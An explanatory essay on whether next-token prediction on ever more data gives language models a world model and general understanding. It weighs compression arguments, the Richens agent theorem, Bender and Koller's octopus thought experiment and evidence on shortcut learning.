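# Whether more training data gives language models a general understanding of the world

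## The claim, the rival reading, and what each predicts

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given what came before. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training sets little by little. Language models now translate, write software and answer examination questions, and usually a single network does all of this. People have asked why such a simple task produces so many abilities for about as long as models have had them. The summary of a podcast interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, includes the question of why GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, seemed to understand so many things when it had learned a "single" task, predicting the next word (Clearer Thinking, 2022).

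According to the general-understanding reading, the network had to learn how the world works to predict that much text, and it performs well across many tasks because of that shared knowledge. According to the many-skills reading, the network learned a great many narrow skills, each tied to patterns in the training data, and the number of skills is poor evidence of understanding.

### How developers make a language model

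Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the example "The best pet is a". The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, such as 0.5 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.001 for "tarantula" (invented figures, counting each word as one token). The training program then compares these probabilities with the actual next token. If it was "cat", the penalty is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. The penalty would be about 0.7 for "dog" and 6.9 for "tarantula". The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then moves on to the next stretch of text.

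Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise the average of $-\ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ over all positions $t$ in the text collection. The formula has no term for pets, grammar or truth. To produce text, the software draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again.

Developers call this stage, the largest one, pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, reports 33 trillion training tokens for the larger of two models. At three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need nearly 190,000 years to read that much. The company's later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 45 trillion tokens, including images.

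A freshly pretrained model continues text, which doesn't always make it useful. Given a question, it may produce another question, because on the web one question often follows another. So developers train it further, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights towards answers that score well. DeepSeek-AI did this separately for mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent work (multi-step jobs that use software tools), then trained a single model to reproduce what the resulting specialist models do. For V4.1-Flash, the substantive changes at this stage were in the data, with automated pipelines producing practice tasks and environments in bulk. DeepSeek-AI reports no new algorithm for this stage.

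It was fair to say that GPT-3 could do things nobody had trained it to do. A 2026 model that writes good code, however, has been trained on a great deal of code and then given practice at coding, because its developers wanted it to code well. Any list of what current models can do mixes unplanned abilities with ones that developers deliberately trained, so the length of the list is weaker evidence of general understanding than it was in 2020. This doesn't show that models learn only separate skills, since practice on code might well strengthen something that other tasks also use.

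### The general-understanding reading

The argument for general understanding has three steps. Training on more, and more varied, data makes a language model better at prediction. Past a certain point, better prediction requires a model of the world that the text describes. A world model gives general ability, because the knowledge that helps to predict the next line of a story about a dropped glass also helps to advise someone on how to pack a glass.

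The idea of a "world model" goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts his 1943 suggestion that an organism might carry a small-scale model of reality in its head and try out actions on it before acting. Researchers in reinforcement learning use a formal version, a function that takes the present state $s$ and an action $a$ and returns probabilities for the next state, $p(s' \mid s, a)$. Researchers use the term more loosely for language models. A workable definition is an internal representation of the states of some domain, and of the rules by which they change, which the system uses to predict or act, so information in the network that never affects the output doesn't count.

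World models also vary in how many kinds of question they can answer. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, using the solar system as the example. At the bottom is a look-up table of memorised answers. Next is a map, which shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, can show that, but not how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. That requires a simulator that includes the forces. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) adds that a world model need not cover everything, since different models may represent different parts of an environment at different levels of abstraction. It is therefore usually better to ask what a system has a world model of, and which questions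 that model is good enough to answer, than to ask whether it has one.

Sutskever linked prediction to understanding in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, saying that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. Beckmann and Queloz describe a more modest mechanism. Texts refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, as an orange Art Deco marvel, and in hundreds of languages. A network that connects all of these to one internal representation can apply what it has learned from any of them to the rest, so it predicts better than a network that treats them separately.

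The steps in this argument can fail independently. Hardly anyone doubts that more data improves prediction. A critic can accept that and still deny that good prediction requires a world model, if a network could get the same scores another way. Someone who accepts both steps may still doubt that the result is general understanding, because a network could contain decent models of chess and street layouts but fail in a domain it has no model of.

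### The many-skills reading

The rival reading starts from the fact that training lowers the penalty in any way available. Often the easiest way is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on familiar cases without representing what makes them right. Mitchell gives several examples from before the present generation of models. A network trained to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant tended to label a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because the photographs with rulers in its dataset more often showed malignant lesions. Another network played the video game Breakout very well, but its performance collapsed when experimenters moved the paddle a few pixels up or down.

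Those were small systems, and Mitchell agrees that today's models are much less brittle. The many-skills claim is that scale has multiplied the shortcuts without replacing them. Models cope with plenty of sentences that nobody has written before, so it is easy to dismiss the crude form of this claim, in which a model merely counts how often words follow one another or approximates a Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine with a stored reply for every input. In the serious form, these shortcuts are rules that can combine. Thousands of partly right rules, each contributing a little, can cover a great many new sentences, and a network with hundreds of billions of weights has room for very many rules.

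Language models have shown abilities that nobody explicitly trained them for. Quanta Magazine mentions guessing film titles from strings of emojis. The developers chose the training objective but did not read the trillions of tokens. Web text very likely contains people playing guessing games with emojis, along with translations, exam papers with answers, and most other things that later looked like unplanned talents. On this view, the developers were surprised because they did not know what was in the data, and their surprise doesn't show that the models learned anything deeper than word patterns. Researchers were similarly surprised to find that the tumour classifier they had built was partly detecting rulers.

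This is a good argument against treating surprise as proof of understanding, but it doesn't show that understanding is absent. Some defenders of the many-skills reading want that stronger conclusion. To reach it, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, add the premise that text alone cannot supply what is missing.

### World models in some places

Beckmann and Queloz describe a hierarchy of mechanisms that coexist in a single model, from verbatim memory and word statistics at the bottom to compact general rules at the top, and they propose asking which of these the model uses on a given task. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell finds some evidence of world models in networks trained on narrow domains such as board games, but no strong evidence of abstract ones in large language models generally. She suspects that people also use a mixture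 of mechanisms. She guesses that limited memory, speed and energy push people towards compact models, and that a machine able to store an enormous number of specific rules is under less pressure to form them.

The middle position is that world models form in some domains and not in others. It is probably the easiest of the three to believe, but no result can contradict it if every success counts as a domain with a world model and every failure as a domain without one. It is testable only if it includes a condition, stated in advance, for when world models form. One such condition is that a few strict rules generate endless cases, so that memorising the cases is harder than learning the rules.

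### Breadth, generality and understanding

Much of the argument goes wrong because people use one word for three properties. Task breadth is the number and variety of tasks a system does well. Generality is the capacity to handle tasks unlike those in training, using abilities shared across tasks. Understanding is having a world model and using it across different tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

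A phrasebook has breadth but neither of the other two properties. It has correct Portuguese sentences for ordering dinner, reporting a theft and asking for a dentist, but it doesn't help the user understand or answer what the dentist says.

On the first day, a quick learner has generality but not yet skill or a working model of the task. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its writer had to log 50 supervised hours at the wheel to qualify for a Florida driving licence, and that this was enough to pass the test. At the start, a learner can do almost nothing in a car and has no working model of how it will respond. Fifty hours are sufficient because the learner brings abilities from elsewhere, such as judging distances and following instructions. By comparison, Waymo's robotaxi driving system has covered more than 200 million miles.

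A chess engine comes closest to having understanding without generality. It represents the board and the rules, and it uses them on games, composed puzzles and absurd positions that no game has reached, but it can do nothing else. One might object that these are all a single task, in which case the engine has a world model but meets only half of the definition. Either way, an excellent model of one domain brings no ability in another.

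This sense of understanding is deliberately minimal and implies nothing about consciousness. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher who appears in Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, thinks understanding also requires being embedded in the world in a way that a chatbot is not. But people on both sides tend to use the minimal sense. *Beyond World Models* (2025) collects statements by LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, who disagree about how much machines have achieved but both connect understanding to having a model of how the world works.

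Generality has a rival definition too. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop talk of a hidden intelligence and define generality as average performance,

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)],$$

where $f_M(t)$ is the score of model $M$ on task $t$, between 0 and 1, and $Q$ is the distribution from which the tasks come. For someone choosing a product this is sensible. For the present question it moves the whole dispute into $Q$. If $Q$ consists of tasks like those in training, the formula measures breadth, and a thick enough phrasebook does very well. If $Q$ consists of tasks unlike them, it measures something close to generality in the other sense. Dhar and colleagues also note that an average hides the pattern of failure: two systems can have the same mean when one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

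### Where the predictions part

| | General-understanding reading | Many-skills reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on familiar tests | High | High |
| Internal structure | Compact representations of states and rules, which many tasks share | Many local rules, some of them in conflict, each active on a narrow band of inputs |
| Altered tasks | Scores hold up if the change makes the problem no harder | Scores drop when the change breaks a familiar pattern, even if the problem is no harder |
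| Learning in a new domain | Fast, because earlier learning transfers | Slow, and dependent on practice in that domain |
| Subjects with little training data | Moderate losses, because general knowledge fills gaps | Scores follow the amount of data on the subject |
| Correlation between scores | Strong, even between tests with little in common | Weak or patchy, after allowing for model size and amount of training |

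The middle position predicts the left column in some domains and the right column in others.

Both readings predict high scores on familiar tests. A system with a good model of the world would pass, but so would a system with enough shortcuts fitted to questions of that kind, so no number of such scores can distinguish the two readings.

Even a question that looks new may fail to separate the claim from the rival reading. In the Harvard article, Keyon Vafa, who studies how to test models for understanding, considers asking a language model in what order to stack things to balance a marble on top of a beach ball on top of a stove pot on top of grass. A model gets this right, though presumably nobody has asked it before, and Vafa grants that this suggests a working grasp of physics (he later argues that such appearances often prove misleading on inspection). But the question already lists the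 objects from top to bottom, so a model could answer by reversing the list, without using any physics. A better test would list the objects in a jumbled order or say that the ball is deflated.

None of the predictions in the table follows strictly from the claim or the rival reading. People also do worse on altered puzzles, so a drop in a model's score is weak evidence until it is compared with human results. A model may also succeed at a supposedly new task because its training data contained the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination.

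Correlations between scores need the most caution. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes for benchmarks (standard tests). At one extreme, model $i$'s score on an item of benchmark $k$ depends on an ability $f_{ik}$ specific to that benchmark, with $\mathrm{Cov}(f_{ik}, f_{ik'}) = 0$ for any two different benchmarks. At the other, a single general factor $g_i$ accounts for everything the scores have in common. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, which makes the first extreme look untenable. But the view that models learn many separate skills doesn't require zero correlation. Larger models with more training pick up more skills of every sort at once, so their scores rise together whether or not the skills are related.

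Forecasters usually predict what AI will be able to do by plotting average scores over time and extending the line. If the general-understanding reading is right, the average tracks one growing ability, so the trend also helps predict performance on tasks that no test covers, including jobs nobody has yet tried to automate. If the many-skills reading is right, the average reflects a growing number of separate skills. Progress in mathematics then doesn't help predict progress in, say, planning a hospital's night shifts, and whether models learn a given task depends on whether data for it exists or somebody produces it. Models could still gain skills very quickly if developers can generate practice tasks automatically, as DeepSeek-AI reports doing, though mainly in the areas those developers choose.

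## Whether predicting text well requires a model of the world

The hardest part of the general-understanding argument to establish is that predicting text well requires a model of the world. Sutskever gave the best-known illustration of this idea in March 2023, in a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers the characters, promises to reveal who committed the crime, and begins, "that person's name is". The task is to predict the next word. Sutskever claims that as a network gets better at predicting such words, it gets better at understanding the text.

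Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The next word often depends on facts that the text doesn't state, such as who had a key to the library.
2. A network that represents those facts can give the right word a higher probability than a network that tracks only which words tend to go together.
3. Training rewards every such gain, so with enough data and a large enough network it will produce the representation.
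4. Many texts depend on the same facts and rules, so the representation will also help with other tasks.

The first two steps are fairly safe. Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world", and many ordinary sentences test knowledge of the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* notes that next-token prediction can teach a model how environments change because the training text describes so many actions and their consequences, even though nobody designed it for that purpose. For example, the next word after "she dropped the glass on the stone floor and it" reports the result of an action, while the next words after "there was glass all over the floor because she had" report the action that caused the result.

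Sutskever's own early evidence for step 3 was a small network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons came to track whether the review was favourable, though the training objective didn't include that distinction. This is an easy case, however, because a reviewer's mood affects nearly every sentence of the review, while the murderer's identity may affect only a few words.

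### Prediction as compression

Sutskever states the general principle in terms of compression: "If you compress the data really well you must extract all the hidden secrets". The link between prediction and compression is exact. When calculated with base-2 logarithms, the training penalty for a token equals the number of bits needed to store it, for anyone who already has the model. In the earlier example of the best pet, "dog" at probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, "cat" at 0.3 takes about 1.7, and "tarantula" at 0.001 takes about 10.

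A method called arithmetic coding achieves these lengths. The encoder divides the line from 0 to 1 in proportion to the model's probabilities, so that "dog" gets the stretch from 0 to 0.5 and "cat" the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8. If the word is "cat", the encoder keeps that stretch and divides it again for the next word. At the end it sends a binary fraction that identifies the final stretch. If the text stops at "cat", the digits 10 are enough, because every binary fraction that begins .10 lies between 0.5 and 0.75. The decoder has the same model, makes the same divisions and reads off the words. For a long text, the encoded length is within a bit or two of the sum of the penalties. Developers who train a language model are therefore training it to compress, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023).

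Delétang and colleagues also measured how well language models compress data. The largest model they tested was Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, trained mainly on text. They compared it with gzip, a standard program that replaces repeated strings with references to earlier ones, with the stronger LZMA2, and with a small network they trained only on Wikipedia. The figures give compressed size as a percentage of the original size and don't count the size of the model.

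| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Image patches | Recorded speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| Small network (3.2 million weights) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion weights) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

On images and speech, the small network made the files more than twice as large, while Chinchilla beat the purpose-built formats, PNG for images (58.5) and FLAC for sound (30.3). (The abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 and 16.4, but it beats both formats either way.) Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's result to in-context learning, in which a model adjusts to patterns in the current input without changing its weights. This is a kind of transfer, and it fits the view that training gives a model general understanding. But it is weak evidence that Chinchilla has a model of what the photographs show, because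 the patterns may be as simple as neighbouring pixels having similar brightness.

The text column matters more here. Gzip removes two thirds of Wikipedia without a model of anything. Since much compression requires no understanding, the argument from prediction has to rest on the later gains, somewhere between LZMA2's 23 percent of the original size and Chinchilla's 8 percent. The measurements don't show whether, or where, in that range a model of the world becomes necessary. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports that models that compress better also score better on tests of ability, but the many-skills reading predicts this too, since a larger stock of shortcuts would improve both.

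Solving the crime in a detective novel may reduce a language model's total prediction loss only slightly. Chinchilla's loss on Wikipedia is about 0.66 bits per character. At that rate, the total loss on a novel of 100,000 words, at six characters a word, is about 400,000 bits. If there are eight suspects and the model considers them equally likely, the murderer's name adds 3 bits. Solving the crime therefore lowers the total by less than one part in 100,000. The model can get some of that reduction without solving the crime. If habits of the genre, such as avoiding the obvious suspect, raise the probability of the right name to one half, following the clues can remove only 1 more bit.

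A defender of the argument can reply that keeping track of who knows what also helps with the dialogue on page 90, and with every other novel in the collection. This is a good reply, but it changes the claim. In the new version, training favours a representation in proportion to how often it helps, so the network may never learn to represent a fact or rule that matters only occasionally.

### When a rule is shorter than a table

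If compression favours understanding, it does so because the shortest description of varied data tends to be the rule that produced it. Suppose a text collection contains sums of two three-digit numbers, and a program must reproduce the answers. The program could store them in a table. There are 810,000 possible questions, so each entry needs about 20 bits to specify the question and about 11 more for the answer, or 31 bits in total. The program could instead be an adder, which carries out the addition. If the adder takes 1,000 bits, it is shorter than any table with more than 32 entries.

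A table of 32 distinct sums takes 992 bits, slightly less than the 1,000 bits assumed for the adder. A table of 33 takes 1,023 bits, so the adder is shorter. For all 810,000 sums, the table needs about 25 million bits, while the adder still needs 1,000. Even if the adder were ten times as long, it would be shorter than the table beyond about 320 sums.

Whether a rule takes less space than a table depends on the number of distinct cases. If a collection contains the same 20 sums a million times each, the table needs 620 bits and stays shorter than the rule however often the sums repeat. More text favours a rule only when it adds new cases of that rule. This quantifies the middle position's condition that world models form where a few strict rules generate more cases than a system can easily memorise. Where facts follow no such rules, a system has to store them individually. The capitals of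 the world's countries can't be described by anything shorter than a list, so even a perfect compressor of human writing would hold enormous tables alongside its rules.

Ray Solomonoff gave the preference for short rules a general form in 1964. His ideal predictor $S$ is a weighted mixture of every predictor that a computer could run, in which a predictor $q$ with a program of $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Each additional bit of program halves the weight. Because the mixture contains $q$, it can never give a sequence less than $q$'s weighted probability, and therefore

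$$-\log_2 S(x_{1:n}) \le -\log_2 q(x_{1:n}) + \ell(q).$$

The left side is the ideal predictor's total penalty, and the right side is any rival's penalty plus the length of the rival's program. That length doesn't grow with the data. If the adder's 1,000 bits cover everything needed to predict the stream of sums, the ideal predictor's total penalty exceeds the adder's by at most 1,000 bits, however many sums arrive. A predictor that guessed the answers without using addition would build up that much extra penalty in about 91 answers.

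Marcus Hutter, one of Delétang's co-authors, built a theory of ideal agents on this predictor. In 2006 he set up a prize for compressing a large extract of Wikipedia, because he believed that compressing human knowledge well takes intelligence. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) places the prize in a tradition that runs from Claude Shannon's 1948 work on codes through Jorma Rissanen's 1978 principle. Under that principle, the best account of some data is the one that makes the total description shortest, including the account itself.

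### What training actually looks for

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it would have to consider every possible program. Neural networks are trained differently, by reducing a penalty that, in its basic form, has no term for length. Using a million weights where a hundred would do therefore does not increase the penalty.

Rissanen's way of counting includes the size of the model, which can make language models look like absurdly poor compressors. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and the Wikipedia file it compressed was 1 gigabyte. With the weights included, Delétang and colleagues report a compressed size of 14,008 percent of the original. That comparison is a little unfair, because the same weights can be used to compress far more text than one file. The 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek-AI reports for its larger V4 model would come to roughly 130 terabytes at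 four bytes a token, nearly a thousand times the size of Chinchilla's weights. A network the size of Chinchilla cannot store that much text word for word, so it has to find regularities. But this only shows that the weights are a short description compared with the text. They could still be vastly longer than the shortest possible description, with room for an immense number of narrow rules.

A better version of the compression argument leaves out the size of the weights. Two people could transmit a text by starting with identical untrained networks and training them as the text arrives, using the network to code each token before training on it. The total message length is then the length of the training program, which is short, plus the bits needed to code the tokens. Engineers call this prequential coding. A network that had only memorised sums would still need about 11 bits to code the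 answer to each new one. If the number of bits falls on sums the network was not trained on, it must have learned something that carries over, which a crude lookup table could not do. Large language models predict new text well, so by this measure they have found structure in it.

Accurate prediction leaves open what kind of structure a network has learned. Suppose a network adds each column of digits separately and ignores carrying. It gets about 30 percent of random three-digit sums right, because the units column produces no carry 55 percent of the time, and the same is true of the tens column. Adding one rule for a carry from the units and another for a carry from the tens makes it right every time. On three-digit sums, whether or not they appeared in training, it is then as accurate as a network that has learned the general rule for addition, so no penalty for errors on those sums can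 distinguish them. They differ on four-digit sums, where the general rule still works but the collection of separate rules has none for a carry from the hundreds. Whether training produces the general rule or the collection has to be tested, and researchers have done so with small networks in worlds whose rules they know.

Sutskever has become more guarded. In his later interview with Patel, in November 2025, he still described pretraining data as the world projected by people onto text. But he also said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that a teenager who has seen a tiny fraction of the data knows much less but knows it more deeply. He did not think that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. These remarks don't contradict the detective story, which was about understanding improving as prediction improves, but they do suggest that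 a network can get much better at prediction and still lack much of what people mean by understanding.

### A theorem about capable agents

Another argument for world models starts from what a system can do. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without representing anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that this is impossible for a certain class of agents.

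Their environment has a finite number of states. In state $s$, action $a$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent can reach every state from every other, has at least two actions available, and always observes its current state. A simple goal is to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are ordered sequences of simple ones, and a goal's depth is the number of simple goals in the sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may either complete every step in a sequence of repairs to a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

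The agent chooses its actions by a fixed rule, given the goal and everything that has happened so far. The crucial assumption is a bound on its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth up to $n$,

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\, P(\text{best possible agent succeeds}).$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, an agent must achieve a goal at least 72 percent of the time if the best agent would achieve it 80 percent of the time.

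Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can set such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out the transition probabilities. Suppose that, unknown to an investigator, a push opens a certain door with probability 0.3. The investigator sets the agent a goal with two alternatives: push the door 100 times and have it open at most $r$ times, or push it 100 times and have it open more than $r$ times. The two plans begin with different actions, so the first move reveals which one the agent has chosen. "More than $r$" is much more likely to succeed when $r$ is 10, and "at most $r$" is more likely to succeed when $r$ is 50. A perfect agent switches between them when $r$ is about 30, so the investigator estimates the probability as 30/100. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome yields the whole transition function, which is a world model in the formal sense.

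An imperfect agent may change over too early or too late. If $p$ is the true probability of an outcome and $\hat p$ the investigator's estimate, the theorem limits the error:

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the door, with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is √(0.42/90), or about 0.07, so the estimate falls between 0.23 and 0.37. Even with a much weaker guarantee, $\delta = 0.9$, an agent gives the probability to within about 0.2. The bound is less informative for rare events. For an outcome with probability 0.001, the first agent's bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard without distinguishing the event from one that never happens.

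Richens and colleagues' second theorem shows that their first depends on the agent having goals that extend beyond its first action. An agent whose goals must all be met immediately after that action can be optimal without its choices placing any limit on the individual probabilities. If the goal is to get through one of two doors on the next push, the agent only needs to know which door is more likely to open. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

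The theorem supports the word "contain" in the paper's title only in the sense that the information can be recovered from the agent's choices. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan, which understanding in the sense defined earlier also requires. An agent that looked up the correct choice for each goal in a huge table would satisfy the theorem too, because an investigator could recover the probabilities from the table. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out an agent that relies on a large stock of separate responses. For an agent that handles every deep goal, though, the table would be impossibly large, and the argument about short descriptions would then favour something more compact.

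### Chance and hidden states

Two of the assumptions are unrealistic for most systems: the agent never acts at random, and it sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both.

The result is somewhat weaker for agents that randomise. An agent that tosses a coin between two plans gets at least half the success rate of an agent that always picks the better one, but its choices don't show which plan is better. The theorem for randomised agents therefore requires $\delta$ below one half. For the door, with $\delta = 0.1$ and 100 pushes, the bound rises only slightly above 0.07, but the agent must now be reliable on goals of depth 201. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, goals with two alternatives are enough, so the agent need not be quite as general as in the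 original statement.

The result extends to hidden states, even where every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals concern the true states and have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually push the door 100 times without knowing that it has. The only decision that matters is the first, which of the two bets to take. To choose correctly, the agent must know the odds. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. An agent to which every state looks the same can then be optimal while knowing nothing about the world behind the observations. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result fail.

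An agent may also have to work in several environments without being told which one it is in. For example, two houses may have identical hallways, with the kitchen on the left in one and on the right in the other. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both houses must have something in memory that distinguishes them when it reaches the hallway. This result is modest, since one remembered detail could be enough. To recover how each environment changes in response to actions, Yamin and colleagues also have to assume that the memory is enough to estimate the value of each action for a range of additional goals.

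### What a language model would have to satisfy

Work outside this literature tends to state the theorem without its conditions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a language model for simulating the environments that software agents work in, describes it as a proof that any agent able to generalise across a sufficiently broad range of tasks must have learned a world model. The theorem doesn't support the further conclusion that current language models must have learned one because they do a very broad range of tasks.

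A freshly pretrained model predicts text and isn't an agent with goals. Its next-token probabilities are, by construction, a one-step model of text. The dispute is about whether it also models the things the text describes. Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks brings it closer to the kind of agent in the theorem, which makes a test possible.

The bound on regret has to hold for each goal in the class, which is the hardest premise for a real system to meet. Suppose a model succeeds on 999 goals out of 1,000 and fails completely on the last, which a perfect agent could have achieved. Its $\delta$ over the whole set is 1, so the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. A high benchmark average therefore doesn't satisfy the premise, because it doesn't show that regret is bounded on every goal. Benchmarks also gather questions from many subjects, whereas the theorem concerns long goals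 in a single environment. Short questions on law, chemistry and cookery are closer to the short-sighted case, in which even perfect answers may not reveal any probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested what happens when the premise fails. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents that did well on average but failed completely on some goals at every depth. A simplified version of their procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals. This suggests that the worst-case condition is stricter than it needs to be. But the environment was very small, with clearly separate states, and no theorem yet extends the result to a language model working on, say, an accounting system.

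The proof relies on a fairly small family of bets about whether a quantity is at most a given number or more than it. A researcher could offer these bets to a language model acting in a simple text game and check whether its choices imply consistent probabilities. Success would be good evidence that it has a model of that game, including the parts it can't see directly, provided that the goals concerned what is true in the game. But a language model receives text and is scored on text during pretraining. Its position is closer to the case that Cifuentes leaves open, in which success depends only on observations and an agent may not need to know what produces them.

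Sutskever's interview with Patel includes an everyday example of a failed deep goal. A programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the fix introduces a second bug. Asked to fix the second, the model brings back the first, and this can repeat indefinitely. Removing both bugs takes a short sequence of sub-goals, and a model stuck in the loop fails at it completely, whatever its average score on coding tests. The model may still have a good representation of the program but plan badly with it. In that case, as Richens and colleagues note, their procedure could underestimate what the model has learned, and examining its internal activations might reveal more.

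## Whether text alone can teach what words refer to

The argument from prediction assumes that a network can learn from text what the text is about. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that it can't, however much text it is trained on. Their claim applies to any system that learns only to predict strings of characters or words.

### Form and meaning

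Bender and Koller use "form" to mean the observable part of language, which includes marks on a page, sounds, and the movements of a signer's hands. They define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent, which is what a speaker uses the expression to convey. Understanding $e$ means recovering $i$. The intent concerns something outside language, which can be nonphysical, such as a bank account or an imaginary world.

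Words also have a conventional meaning that stays constant across contexts, and the listener has to infer the speaker's intent from it. The name "Napoleon" conventionally refers to an emperor, but a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon" wants them to tuck a hand inside their coat.

A text collection contains the $e$ of each pair but not the $i$, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of training on text can teach the relation. They make the same point about a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. If the model never saw a program run, they think it would have no way to learn what a program outputs, because the code doesn't include instructions for executing it.

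### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

O handles small talk well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what ropes and coconuts are, but B often responded to similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and O can't help. Bender and Koller gave a similar request to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

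The story conflates two failures. O couldn't pick a coconut out of a pile of objects, which requires connecting words to perception. O also couldn't advise A about the bear, but that task involves only text. Someone who had read enough survival manuals could explain how to tie a sharp stone to a stick without being able to recognise either by sight. Current models do give sensible advice about bears, which counts against the story's prediction about advice but not its claim about recognising objects.

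Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, since O, the octopus, can listen for as long as it likes. This is plausible for the coconut catapult but much less so for the bear attack, because two castaways' chat lacks much of what a web-sized collection contains. They add that people always have new things to say, so without meaning O would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But O could compute replies instead of memorising them, just as an adder can compute sums it was never given while being far smaller than a table of them.

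### Readers who supply the meaning

O fools A partly because A does the interpreting. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) extends this point to language models. People communicate by guessing at each other's beliefs and intentions, and they do this with any text in a language they know, even when they know nothing about the writer. They therefore find coherence in text from a system that had nothing to convey. The paper calls such a system a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) because it joins up word sequences from its training data according to how they tend to combine. In one of the paper's examples, Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police read the translation as a threat and arrested him.

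This is a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot understands. But readers would get the same impression whether or not the system had a model of the world, so their readiness to find meaning can't show that it lacks one. To show that, Bender, Gebru and colleagues rely on the argument about training data and on tests of models such as Google's BERT, from 2018. In one test that Bender and Koller cite, BERT's score on judging arguments fell to chance when experimenters added copies of the examples with one part negated, so that telltale words no longer favored either answer. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna still describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text.

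### A machine that only looks things up

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an imaginary machine that is the limiting case of breadth without understanding. Its programmers list every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the user's next sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

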